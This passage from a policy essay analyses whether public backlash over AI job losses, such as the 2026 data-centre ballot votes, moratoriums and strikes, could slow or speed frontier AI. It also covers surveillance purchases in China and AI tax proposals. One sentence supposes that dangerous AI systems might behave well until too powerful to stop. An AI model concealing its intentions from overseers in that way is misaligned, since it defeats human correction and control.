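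One weakness of the prediction is that the evidence linking unemployment to votes comes largely from periods when unemployment rose as growth fell. Hall accepts that the link may not hold in a boom. The threshold may also be too high. Fortune reports that data centres became prominent in major races before the 2026 midterms, while unemployment was falling. Hall thinks opposition to data centres may be more about unwanted local building than about AI, but a moratorium on building them could slow AI development whatever its supporters' motives.

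A two-point rise could also be too low a threshold. Unemployment rose by five or six points in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, and much of the anger went to banks and the government. Two points would therefore be enough only if voters agreed that AI was the cause, which the current slow hiring makes hard to establish. If AI cut jobs during a recession, as Goldman Sachs expects, people could blame the recession, the president, immigrants or China. Hall's prediction depends on the public blaming AI, but the evidence from trade and robots suggests that this is the part least likely to follow automatically from job losses.

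Even voters who blame AI may not know which party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. A swing against the president's party could therefore bring in a government with no plan to restrict AI.

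## Could a backlash slow or halt frontier AI?

In 2026, opponents of AI in the United States blocked building projects, won pauses on permits and helped remove politicians, all before there was mass unemployment or a political party with a plan. Most of these fights were about the data centres where companies train and run AI models. They are the best evidence so far of how a backlash can affect frontier AI, though few of them began over job losses.

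### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres in the midterm elections of 3 November. The usual summary is that development lost 40 of 41 votes. Cameron takes this figure from J.P. Morgan Asset Management, while *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) credits the election-tracking website Ballotpedia and results collected by the broadcaster CNBC.

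Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) counts 46 out of 47 measures going against development. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio and one win for development, in Harwood, North Dakota. The counts probably differ because of how widely each counter searched. Lundry's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026), combined Ballotpedia's list with another national list, county records and local reporting.

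Neither score reflects national opinion, because the 47 measures drew only about 260,000 votes and places rarely vote on data centres unless there is a local dispute over one. Four of the measures came from one Ohio town, Wilmington, where voters overturned rezonings for a project that had reportedly already collapsed. Another ten were advisory, so they can't block a data centre by themselves.

Opponents of data centres averaged 79% of the vote on specific projects, but only 51% on five procedural rules that didn't mention data centres. In Harwood, about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. People seem much more willing to oppose a building they can picture than to support a procedure. A ban on training larger AI models would be more remote from their lives than either.

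Some politicians were voted out, but these were ordinary electoral defeats, not political instability. Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Democrats who campaigned against the boom in data centre construction won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of construction.

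It is also unclear how many votes data centres changed. Lundry describes a poll, paid for by OpenAI, that split its sample at random. The pollster asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". The pollster first asked the other half whether those positions had mattered at all, and 33% said yes. Only 3% of voters named data centres as their most important issue.

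### Electricity bills and lost jobs

Most complaints about data centres are about their effects on people nearby. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control as objections. In the OpenAI-funded poll, 23% picked higher electricity bills as their worry about data centres, 15% picked harms from AI, 15% picked strain on the grid and 13% picked water use. Job losses can account for only part of the 15% who picked harms from AI.

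Public subsidy is another grievance. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who contrasted school closures with the billions that Texas gives data centres. The state's tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) nonetheless describes the land disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life, much as Amodei does. Both explanations can be true, since a resident may publicly object to her electricity bill and also worry about her son's career.

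But they imply different ways of ending the opposition. A company can pay for grid upgrades, use less water or give its neighbours credits on their bills. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that developers have started to offer such credits. None of these measures would satisfy someone who fears losing her job to AI.

If AI does cause large job losses, the campaigns against data centres could give displaced workers the organisation they now lack. By 2028 an unemployed graduate might find a local group that already has leaders, a mailing list and experience of winning a vote.

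### Pauses on building

American local governments passed 173 moratoriums on data centres in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). By October there were more than 300.

States have been slower to act. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that New York decided in July to impose a pause of up to a year on new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, to protect the environment and the electricity grid. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) adds that 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict new data centres. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Seven local pauses then passed there in November.

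*Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes a series of escalating steps that Texas governor Abbott took while facing an election. On 21 September, six weeks before the vote, he told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centres. He lost to Hinojosa, and two weeks later the regulator was resuming approvals (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Hinojosa has promised another pause until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

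Fear of losing an election can therefore change policy on AI infrastructure within weeks, long before any rioting. The change may be just as easy to reverse. J.P. Morgan's Stephanie Aliaga, whom Cameron quotes, found that efforts to slow construction before the election had either been temporary or struggled to advance.

### Whether refusals cut computing capacity or move it

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual construction projects, found that data centres planned in areas with local moratoriums would be able to use about 21 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. One GW is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SemiAnalysis found that only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, were likely to face delays. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoriums don't apply to a project's site, to the permit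 it needs, or at the time it needs one. For example, a project may not need its next permit until after the moratorium has expired.

SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 GW in 2027. If all 2.3 GW dropped out of that year and nothing replaced it, the loss would be about 6%. The actual loss is probably smaller, because companies can build in another county or state, just as the inventor of the spinning jenny left Lancashire. If chips become scarcer than buildings, as Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) think could happen in *Datacenters 2027*, a lost site may not matter at all, because the chips would go elsewhere.

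These estimates may be too low. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to companies that want to hear construction is on schedule, and its 2.3 GW figure excludes the Texas pause. Brookings reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects. The difference may be partly due to companies giving up on sites after hostile public meetings, even where there is no moratorium.

Construction planned for 2028 is more vulnerable. Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 62.2 GW of American additions that year, and developers have not started building most of it. Texas accounts for close to 30%, or about 18 GW. If Hinojosa's pause delayed every Texan project by six months, and companies had planned to finish them at an even pace through the year, about 9 GW, or 15% of the national total, would slip into 2029.

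That is close to a worst case for Texas alone. Goldman Sachs argues that limits on new permits don't stop projects already under way, according to MacroBusiness' *As the tide goes out, AI's been swimming naked* (2026). But other states could follow, and those where at least one candidate for governor proposed a pause have about 30 GW planned for 2028, nearly half the national total.

Even a 15% shortfall in computing power would not delay frontier AI by much. For illustration, if a company's computing power doubles every year, having 6% less than planned would set it back by about one month, and having 15% less by about three. The company could also protect its research by rationing what customers use, which would slow deployment before development. A backlash would have to stop most new construction for years to have a large effect, and so far it has mostly delayed or moved a small part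 of that construction.

### Employees, unions and European opponents

Workers at technology companies have also campaigned over AI. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter criticising the company's rush to build AI. They asked for clean power for data centres, limits on surveillance and a say for ordinary staff in layoffs related to AI. The signatories were about 0.3% of Amazon's roughly 350,000 office staff. Amazon had announced 14,000 office job cuts a month earlier and announced 16,000 more in January 2026.

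Unions are divided over AI. Construction unions generally support data centres, which give electricians and pipefitters years of work. Unions of writers, actors and call-centre staff, whose jobs AI threatens, want limits on how employers use it. A moratorium would immediately take work away from construction workers, while any office jobs it saved would be hard to identify.

Unions have had their clearest success so far in limiting how employers use AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's writers won a contract that stops studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. It protects writers' pay and credits but didn't require any AI company to change its research.

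Europeans were fighting data centres before the American backlash began. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a party that opposed Meta's planned data centre came first in the local election of March 2022, and Meta abandoned the site that July. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new applications from data centres around Dublin the same year. These disputes were about land and electricity, and the companies kept training larger models elsewhere. Protests against AI itself have been much smaller. A few dozen people joined one outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025.

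### Attacks on people

Two attacks in April 2026 raised fears that opposition to AI would become violent. Someone attacked the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note objecting to data centres. Four days later, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, and investigators reported finding writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. The criminal complaint contains only allegations. If the reported motives are accurate, neither attack was about lost jobs.

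Terrorism researchers have mostly studied how violent people might use AI. Some now ask whether AI could also create the conditions in which people turn to violence. One framework identifies three areas of grievance:

- the economy, including lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the local costs of data centres
- the state, including weak regulation, surveillance and military uses of AI
- personal life, including isolation and direct harm from an AI system

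The framework adds two reasons why AI might be worse than earlier technology. First, it is often hard to tell who is responsible for a decision that involves AI. If a program rejects a woman's benefit claim, its designers may never have heard of her, so she may direct her anger at whoever is most visible. Second, AI spreads faster than courts and legislatures can respond, which may convince people that lawful complaints are useless.

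One objection to the framework is that almost none of the hundreds of millions of people with such grievances attack anyone. Supporters can reply that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, and that other processes lead a very small number of people from anger to action. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radical opinions from radical action because most people with extreme views never act on them.

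That reply is reasonable, but it means the framework can't predict how much violence will occur. If two out of 100 million people with a grievance against AI commit attacks, and job losses double the number of aggrieved people, the same rate would produce four attackers. Their attacks would be terrible for the victims but wouldn't threaten a government. The framework is also so broad that almost any attacker would fit it, whether he feared extinction, unemployment or surveillance.

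Violence could also weaken the backlash. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated in 2020 that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white American voters towards the Republicans, whereas peaceful civil rights protests had helped the Democrats. Campaigners for a moratorium need the support of moderate voters, who may not want to be on the same side as an attacker. But if governments treat ordinary critics of AI as extremists, they would give those critics a reason to stop trusting lawful politics.

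### A plan to turn unrest into a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred want to turn unrest over automation into an international ban on frontier research. They start from an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that preventing small AI accidents may be a mistake, because accidents could frighten the world into a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that accidents are unpredictable and that companies can describe a small one as a glitch. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they were too powerful to stop, so there might be no useful warning.

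Sterri and Skjelbred argue that mass job loss would be harder to dismiss and would bring in people who now take little interest in AI safety, including trade unions and the owners of small firms that AI threatens. They expect labour movements to coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety experts could, and to press many governments at once to sign and enforce a ban.

The plan depends on workers losing their jobs quickly. If displacement is gradual, some will find new jobs, governments will placate others with concessions, and the rest may blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

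They accept that this is ethically dubious, because it allows serious harm to workers now to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. They argue that allowing automation is less objectionable than allowing accidents, because society already permits firms to replace workers with machines if they give proper notice. That defence does not cover the part of the plan that involves campaigning to stop dismissed workers from receiving benefits, which employers who automate jobs do not normally do.

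Sterri and Skjelbred also list ways in which the plan could backfire. Unemployed experts might use AI to cause mass harm. Economic chaos might increase the risk of war or bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international agreement less likely. The German evidence makes the danger of authoritarian government more serious, since the Nazis gained more votes where cuts in public spending were deeper. Campaigners who opposed income support would therefore add to the risk that their own plan fails.

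A gentler alternative would be to slow automation from the start. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone could build a coalition for this before workers felt threatened. They also argue that a ban on deployment alone would let investors finance research while they waited for it to end. When the ban ended, much more capable models would arrive all at once, bringing greater risks and more sudden job losses than a gradual release would.

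The plan would also be hard to carry out honestly, because one group of campaigners would have to speed up automation while another organised the people it harmed. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that the strategy could undermine itself if the public learned of it, but they have already described it in a published paper.

The biggest weakness may be that a ban on frontier research would not give displaced workers their jobs back. A translator who has lost her clients to an existing model would still have to compete with that model. A ban would offer more to people who still have jobs and expect the next model to replace them. This group could be large, but its members would have to act on a prediction, and the experiments on warnings about automation suggest that few people do.

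### Whether job politics would crowd out safety

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Leicht is less confident that worries about jobs would help the campaign for safer AI. He expects them to dominate AI politics because people notice job losses and care about them when they vote, and because politicians have for generations promised to protect jobs. The risk that a future model might escape human control has none of these advantages. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, in January 2025, reporters repeatedly asked about employment.

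Leicht thinks people who campaign for AI safety have three options, all of them risky. They could join forces with threatened workers, as supporters of California's 2024 safety bill did when they sought help from the actors' union. That could win them public support but would make officials who favour technology harder to persuade. They could ally with the technology industry, but a backlash against it could then hurt them too. Or they could stay neutral, though neither side might then consider their proposals worth a fight. Even if most stayed neutral, a few safety groups that took sides could damage the reputation of the rest.

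The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Leicht predicted that politicians might withdraw easy permits and help with power supplies even before large-scale job losses appeared. Several states have now restricted permits, though mainly because of concerns about electricity and water. The argument was right that safety would not dominate the debate, but the main concern was household bills rather than jobs. Hinojosa's conditions for ending her promised pause, for example, are new standards on water, electricity, air and property rights, which developers could meet without testing their models for dangerous abilities.

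Labour politics could still make AI safer by accident. A union might reduce some risks from faulty AI by winning a rule that requires human approval for important decisions. A tax on automation could also reduce the money available for research. A government would still need other ways to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Whether dangerous AI would arrive first

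A dangerous AI model could arrive before mass layoffs do, and a backlash over the layoffs would then come too late to prevent it. One company can build such a model, but AI can't replace large numbers of people until thousands of employers reorganise their work, which most American workplaces have not yet done.

The delay between building a model and using it may be shortest in AI research, because a company can use its own model without selling it or persuading cautious customers to trust it. AI companies already use their models for much of their programming and some of their research, while American unemployment remains low. If this work makes the next model better at research, and that model improves the one after it, capabilities could advance much faster than the rest of the economy changes. Research also depends on experiments and scarce computing power, so the acceleration could be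 modest, but even that would leave less time for a political movement to form.

Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier models are too expensive to build without customers. Investors will stop paying unless they expect a profit, so companies must keep releasing products to show that the next model is worth financing. On this view, automation should spread through the economy before models become capable enough to threaten humanity.

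The building boom is evidence against the strongest form of that reply. Davis and Olson put its cost at $10 trillion and report that developers have signed $1 trillion in leases, although the feared mass layoffs have not happened. Investors are evidently willing to pay for what they expect AI to do later. AI companies can also earn money from tools that help employees without replacing them. The reply would be stronger if several years of disappointing revenue made investors less patient.

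Opposition to data centres began before mass layoffs, which partly answers the timing objection. Sterri and Skjelbred write that the expectation of widespread automation could be enough to mobilise people. But an international ban would be harder to get than a pause on permits, which takes one signature, because many governments would have to agree to it. Negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention lasted more than a decade, and the treaty came into force in 1997, more than four years after countries began signing it. A ban that took that long would come too late if dangerous models were only a few years away.

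### One country stopping alone

A US halt to data centre construction would slow frontier AI much more than a halt anywhere else. A Dutch ban on new data centres, for example, would have no visible effect on the frontier. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add about 50 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, with 38 GW, or about three-quarters, in the United States.

Even the United States could not stop AI development by itself. American companies could try to build abroad, though they would need electricity, chips and a willing host government, and foreign developers could continue at home. If foreign developers were one year behind and kept working at the same pace, they would catch up after a one-year American halt and be a year ahead after two. They might progress more slowly with less American work to copy, but the US government could not rely on that. Fear of falling behind would give it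 a reason to end a halt early or never begin one.

An agreement among all the countries with frontier developers would avoid this problem. It might be easier to check than many arms agreements, because the largest training projects need enormous buildings and power supplies. But checking would become harder over time. As researchers find more efficient methods, companies need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit on computing power would prevent less each year.

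Sterri and Skjelbred's labour route to such an agreement also requires workers to put pressure on every government that matters, but China does not allow independent trade unions, and it imprisoned two organisers of the Liaoyang protests. American unions might persuade Congress to support a ban, but no counterpart in China could lawfully demand the same.

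## Could unrest speed up AI development?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) documents that unrest in China led local police to buy more facial recognition AI, and that the companies that sold it went on to produce more software. The study is the most direct evidence that unrest can raise the output of AI companies.

### Protests and police purchases in China

Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports, including demonstrations, demands for aid or a change of policy, and threats of boycotts. They searched nearly 3 million government contracts for purchases from China's 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Of these companies, 1,095 had won at least one contract from the police or another security agency. One contract, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million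 people.

Police bought more AI in the quarter after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest, or about 18 incidents, was associated with about 0.7 extra contracts, on top of an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases had hardly increased before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

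A fast-growing city might have more protests and more money to spend on software. To rule out this explanation, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but gives the police no obvious reason to buy AI. Suppose protests break out across China on the same day, and a storm keeps people at home in one city but not in a similar city nearby. If only the police in the city without the storm then buy more AI, the protest is the likely reason.

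The researchers combined 18 daily weather measurements with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day, and used an algorithm to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The estimated effect on purchases roughly doubled when they used only the unrest that this method predicted. Bad weather can also hurt a local economy, but accounting for local income and government revenue barely changed the result.

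### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that favoured unrest increased it less in places where the police had already bought more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases reduced this effect by about a quarter. Where the police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

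This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. In the simplest version of the analysis, a result this strong would occur about 5% of the time even if AI had no effect. The police also chose how much AI to buy, and the forces that bought the most may have been changing their methods in other ways. Still, Beraja says in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) that the technology seems effective in "chilling unrest".

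### What the companies did next

Beraja and colleagues also followed companies before and after their first security contract from a place where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Chinese companies must register new software and major upgrades with the government, so the researchers could count each company's products. Two years after the contract, a company had produced about ten more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

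A contract brings a company money and may also give it access to police video. Engineers can use what they learn from a city's cameras to improve a system for a shopping centre. Winning a contract also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start to export its AI, though from a very low level.

Security contracts from calmer places increased companies' output of commercial software almost as much as contracts from places with more unrest. The contracts themselves therefore seem to have caused the increase, and unrest seems to have mattered because it led to more contracts. A government could probably get a similar result by buying the same software to fight ordinary crime.

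The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, which summarizes the 2021 draft, reports about three extra government products and four extra commercial ones, whereas the published study found between three and four government products and about five commercial ones. Another estimate, which is hard to believe, is that companies headquartered in places with unrest produced about 24 extra products in two years even though they never won a contract. That is more than twice the gain among companies that won contracts, so something else may have been helping software companies in those places.

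Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions rather than breakthroughs. They do not think that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of the country's success in AI. They also could not tell whether facial recognition drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

### From facial recognition to frontier models

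Police had a huge supply of video of identifiable people, which facial-recognition companies badly needed. Frontier models learn mostly from text, computer code and practice at set tasks, and police have no special supply of those. A protest in one city would therefore help the developer of a general-purpose model much less than it would help a facial-recognition company.

Frontier AI is also far more expensive. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus costs about $41 billion. A few police contracts could transform a company that releases six products a quarter, but they would have little effect on the finances of a company renting a campus on that scale. Only national governments could buy enough AI to have a significant effect, and they would probably start by buying existing models. That would increase deployment and give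 developers some extra revenue, but it would not necessarily lead to a more capable model.

Chinese police could also buy surveillance systems without worrying about the next election. In a democracy, using AI to watch people protesting about AI might make the backlash worse. The Chinese study makes it plausible that a government afraid of unrest would buy more from AI companies, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much faster frontier models would improve.

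### Governments that need the money

Unrest could also discourage governments from slowing AI if they needed the industry's growth to pay for policies that would calm the public. A government that promised displaced workers an income would need a lot of revenue, and the companies that had displaced them would be an obvious source. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. He suggested funding a basic income, if one became necessary, by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax.

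So far the United States does not depend on AI to that extent. Companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. But in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that GDP is only 0.3% higher than it would have been without the building boom. When the accompanying rise in share prices is included, the estimate is that GDP is 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

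The main reason is imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI investment contributed less to American growth in 2025 once they subtracted imports.

People still cite a much larger figure, Furman's calculation that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He warned at the time that the economy would have grown without that investment, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. A politician who believes that AI accounts for nearly all growth will be more afraid of a moratorium than one who believes the newer estimate.

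In Furman's model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be lower by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. This is only one model, and it leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that this gain appears small so far.

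The extra tax revenue is small compared with the possible cost of income support. The 0.6% is worth about $200 billion a year. If the federal government collects about 17% of that in tax, it gains roughly $34 billion, not counting tax on investors' capital gains. Supporting the 15 million displaced workers in Goldman Sachs's estimate could cost $450 billion a year. Tax revenue from AI would cover that cost only if the industry were much larger or its tax rate much higher.

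The economy might depend more on AI after mass layoffs. Furman's estimates are for a country near full employment, where the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to offset some of the extra spending. If unemployment were 10%, the Fed would have little reason to do that, so each data centre would add more to output and employment, and a governor might find it harder to refuse one.

### Sharing the profits of AI

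Several American politicians want to tie public payments to the AI industry's success. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal by three members of the House of Representatives to tax large AI companies on either their revenue or the value of the tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that their models read and write. The rates would be 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue when unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment above that level. The government would spend the money on jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

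A 3% tax would need about $15 trillion of AI revenue, nearly half of American GDP, to raise $450 billion. The higher rates that would apply during mass unemployment would reduce the revenue needed, but the programme would still need a very large AI industry. The tax could slow deployment a little by making AI more expensive, but it could also give the government a reason to want more AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders has a more drastic proposal, which would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to hand over half of their shares to a public fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026) reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would initially pay each American about $1,000 a year.

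Sanders also wants the fund's board to use its votes to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. This could conflict with the aim of paying the public, because the annual payout would depend on what the shares were worth. If the board blocked a product and the companies lost a tenth of their value, each person would eventually get about $100 less a year. People who had lost their jobs might accept that, but everyone else would have a reason to complain. The bill would also forbid the fund from selling its shares, so the payments would have to come from company dividends. Many AI companies don't make a profit yet, so they would have to grow before they could pay dividends.

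The idea of a public stake has support well beyond the left. President Trump has predicted that "the public will become very rich" if AI companies give something back (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). On Sanders's assumptions, a 5% stake would pay each person about $100 a year. The British member of parliament Liam Byrne wants a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the proceeds (Byrne, 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*).

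A government can still restrict an industry that it taxes. Many governments have raised large sums from tobacco taxes for decades and have also banned tobacco advertising and smoking in public buildings. But smoking kills people and few non-smokers defend it, whereas a yearly payment from AI companies would give every household income that it could lose if the industry were restricted. Dependence on these payments would probably do more to prevent a halt in AI development than to speed up research.

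### Employers who want fewer workers

Employers may automate faster if workers become more expensive or less reliable. American farms did this after 1964, when the government ended the bracero programme, which had brought in seasonal workers from Mexico. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in 2018 that wages rose no faster in the states that lost many of these workers than in other states. Farmers used machines instead where they could, and mechanical harvesters quickly took over California's tomato fields.

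Higher minimum wages can have a similar effect. Using American data from 1980 to 2015, Grace Lordan and David Neumark found that increases in the minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled workers in jobs that machines could do. Unrest might therefore speed up automation if it won concessions that made staff more expensive. For example, suppose an employer keeps a clerk who costs $50,000 a year because an AI system that can do the same work costs $55,000. If the government then pays for income support with a 15% levy on wages, the clerk costs $57,500 and the employer has a reason to switch.

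How governments fund income support therefore matters. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates thinks the current tax system already "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and wants to correct this by taxing AI tokens and robots. In the example, a 2% tax on the AI system would add only $1,100 to its price, too little to save the clerk's job after the wage levy. Funding the income support from general taxation would leave the clerk cheaper than the AI system.

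Mass unemployment would also give employers less reason to replace workers with AI. When many people are looking for work, employers can hire them for less, and those who have jobs are less likely to strike. To speed up AI development, unrest would have to make workers more expensive or less dependable despite these effects. That is most likely in occupations with strong unions or legal protection, where pay doesn't fall easily.

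Tomato growers mostly bought machines that engineers had already developed, so they changed deployment rather than development. Demand from employers could still speed up frontier AI by increasing developers' revenue, and strikes in nineteenth-century Britain may have led employers to pay for new inventions. But AI companies already know what employers want and have strong reasons to build models that can replace office workers, so a wave of strikes would only bring them a few more customers.

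### Rivals abroad

Leaders who don't want to slow AI can argue that a foreign rival would overtake them. Vice President JD Vance made this argument in a May 2025 interview, when he worried that China would carry on if the United States paused. That July, the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. American unemployment was low at the time, so unrest prompted neither the remark nor the title. Unrest would make the argument more useful, because a government that refused its citizens' demands would need a more appealing justification than company profits.

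Unrest in one country could also speed up AI development in a rival country. If Chinese officials responded to protests by buying more AI, American officials might see only the increased spending and raise their own support for the technology. This could start a race that neither government wanted. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led many Americans to believe in a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the United States built hundreds of missiles in the following years. Governments today know even less about what rival AI laboratories have achieved, because AI models can't be counted in aerial photographs as missiles can.

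Yet local opposition sometimes outweighs fear of foreign rivals. Governor Abbott paused permits in Texas even though his party's president opposed slowing AI down. A governor facing an election may care more about electricity bills than about China, and can leave national security to Washington. Foreign competition would matter more to a president, who would get the blame if the country fell behind.

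Competition with a rival may lead leaders to refuse a halt in AI development without leading them to speed it up. Unrest would speed it up by this route only if leaders did more than they would have done anyway, such as giving developers public land, cheap loans or quicker permits. Rivalry has so far produced such help without unrest, so it is hard to say how much unrest would add.

### How instability affects investment

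Political instability usually reduces investment. The economists Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti tested this in 1996 using data on 71 countries from 1960 to 1985. They combined coups, assassinations, deaths in mass violence and the absence of democracy into an index of instability. Countries with more inequality tended to be less stable, and less stable countries invested a smaller share of their income. If AI made a country much more unequal, it could likewise make that country less stable and reduce investment.

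Alesina and Perotti's measure mostly captures events far more serious than a march against layoffs, and many of the countries they studied were poor. A weak economy can also cause a coup, although they used statistical methods to separate the two directions of causation. Milder uncertainty in more stable countries seems to have a smaller effect. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook found in 2012, using data from 48 countries, that companies invested an average of 4.8% less in national election years than in other years.

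Companies hold back because they can't easily undo a large investment. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion. Imagine that it will be worth $10 billion if all goes well, but that there is a 20% chance that the next government will forbid it to operate, in which case the owner can recover half of the cost. Building now brings an expected profit of

0.8 × $1.8 billion − 0.2 × $4.1 billion = $0.62 billion.

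If the owner waits for the election and builds only if the project is safe, the expected profit is 0.8 × $1.8 billion, or $1.44 billion. Waiting is better unless a year's delay would reduce the value of the campus by more than about $1 billion.

A year's delay might well badly hurt a company racing to build the best model, so AI companies may keep building through political trouble that would stop a hotel chain or a car maker. The local moratoriums of 2026 did not end the construction boom, but they were a much smaller threat than a government in danger of falling.

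AI companies are also vulnerable because they increasingly need outside funding. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. The rest has to come from lenders and outside investors, often through separate companies that own a data centre and rent it to a technology firm.

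These lenders do not share the developers' reasons to hurry. A pension fund that has lent money against a data centre gains nothing extra if the centre's tenant builds the best model, but it could lose a lot if a new government shut the building, so it would ask for a higher interest rate or lend elsewhere. If developers borrowed half of the $10.3 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American buildout to require by 2032, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost them about $50 billion a year.

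Falling share prices could do further damage. Furman found that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. If unrest frightened their shareholders into selling, the companies would find it harder to raise money, and households that owned the shares would spend less. Tax revenue would fall just as displaced workers needed help, so a government that had relied on AI to pay for income support would be short of money.

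The Chinese study and the research on investment may both be right, because they concern different levels of unrest. The Chinese incidents were local and gave investors no reason to think the regime would fall. Protests like these could bring AI companies more government business without alarming their lenders. Unrest that threatened the government itself would be more likely to slow AI development, at least where private investors fund it.

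Investors might also move their money to a calmer country, but few places could quickly replace the American sites. A government that considered AI vital could instead lend to developers itself or promise to buy their services. It would then be borrowing to fund data centres while its citizens demanded income support, and it would probably want more control over the companies in return.

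## Would governments facing unrest militarise AI?

A government that fears its own citizens can give them some of what they want or use force to keep them quiet. Militarising AI would appeal most to a government that had chosen force. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) contains the best-known model of the choice between concessions and force.

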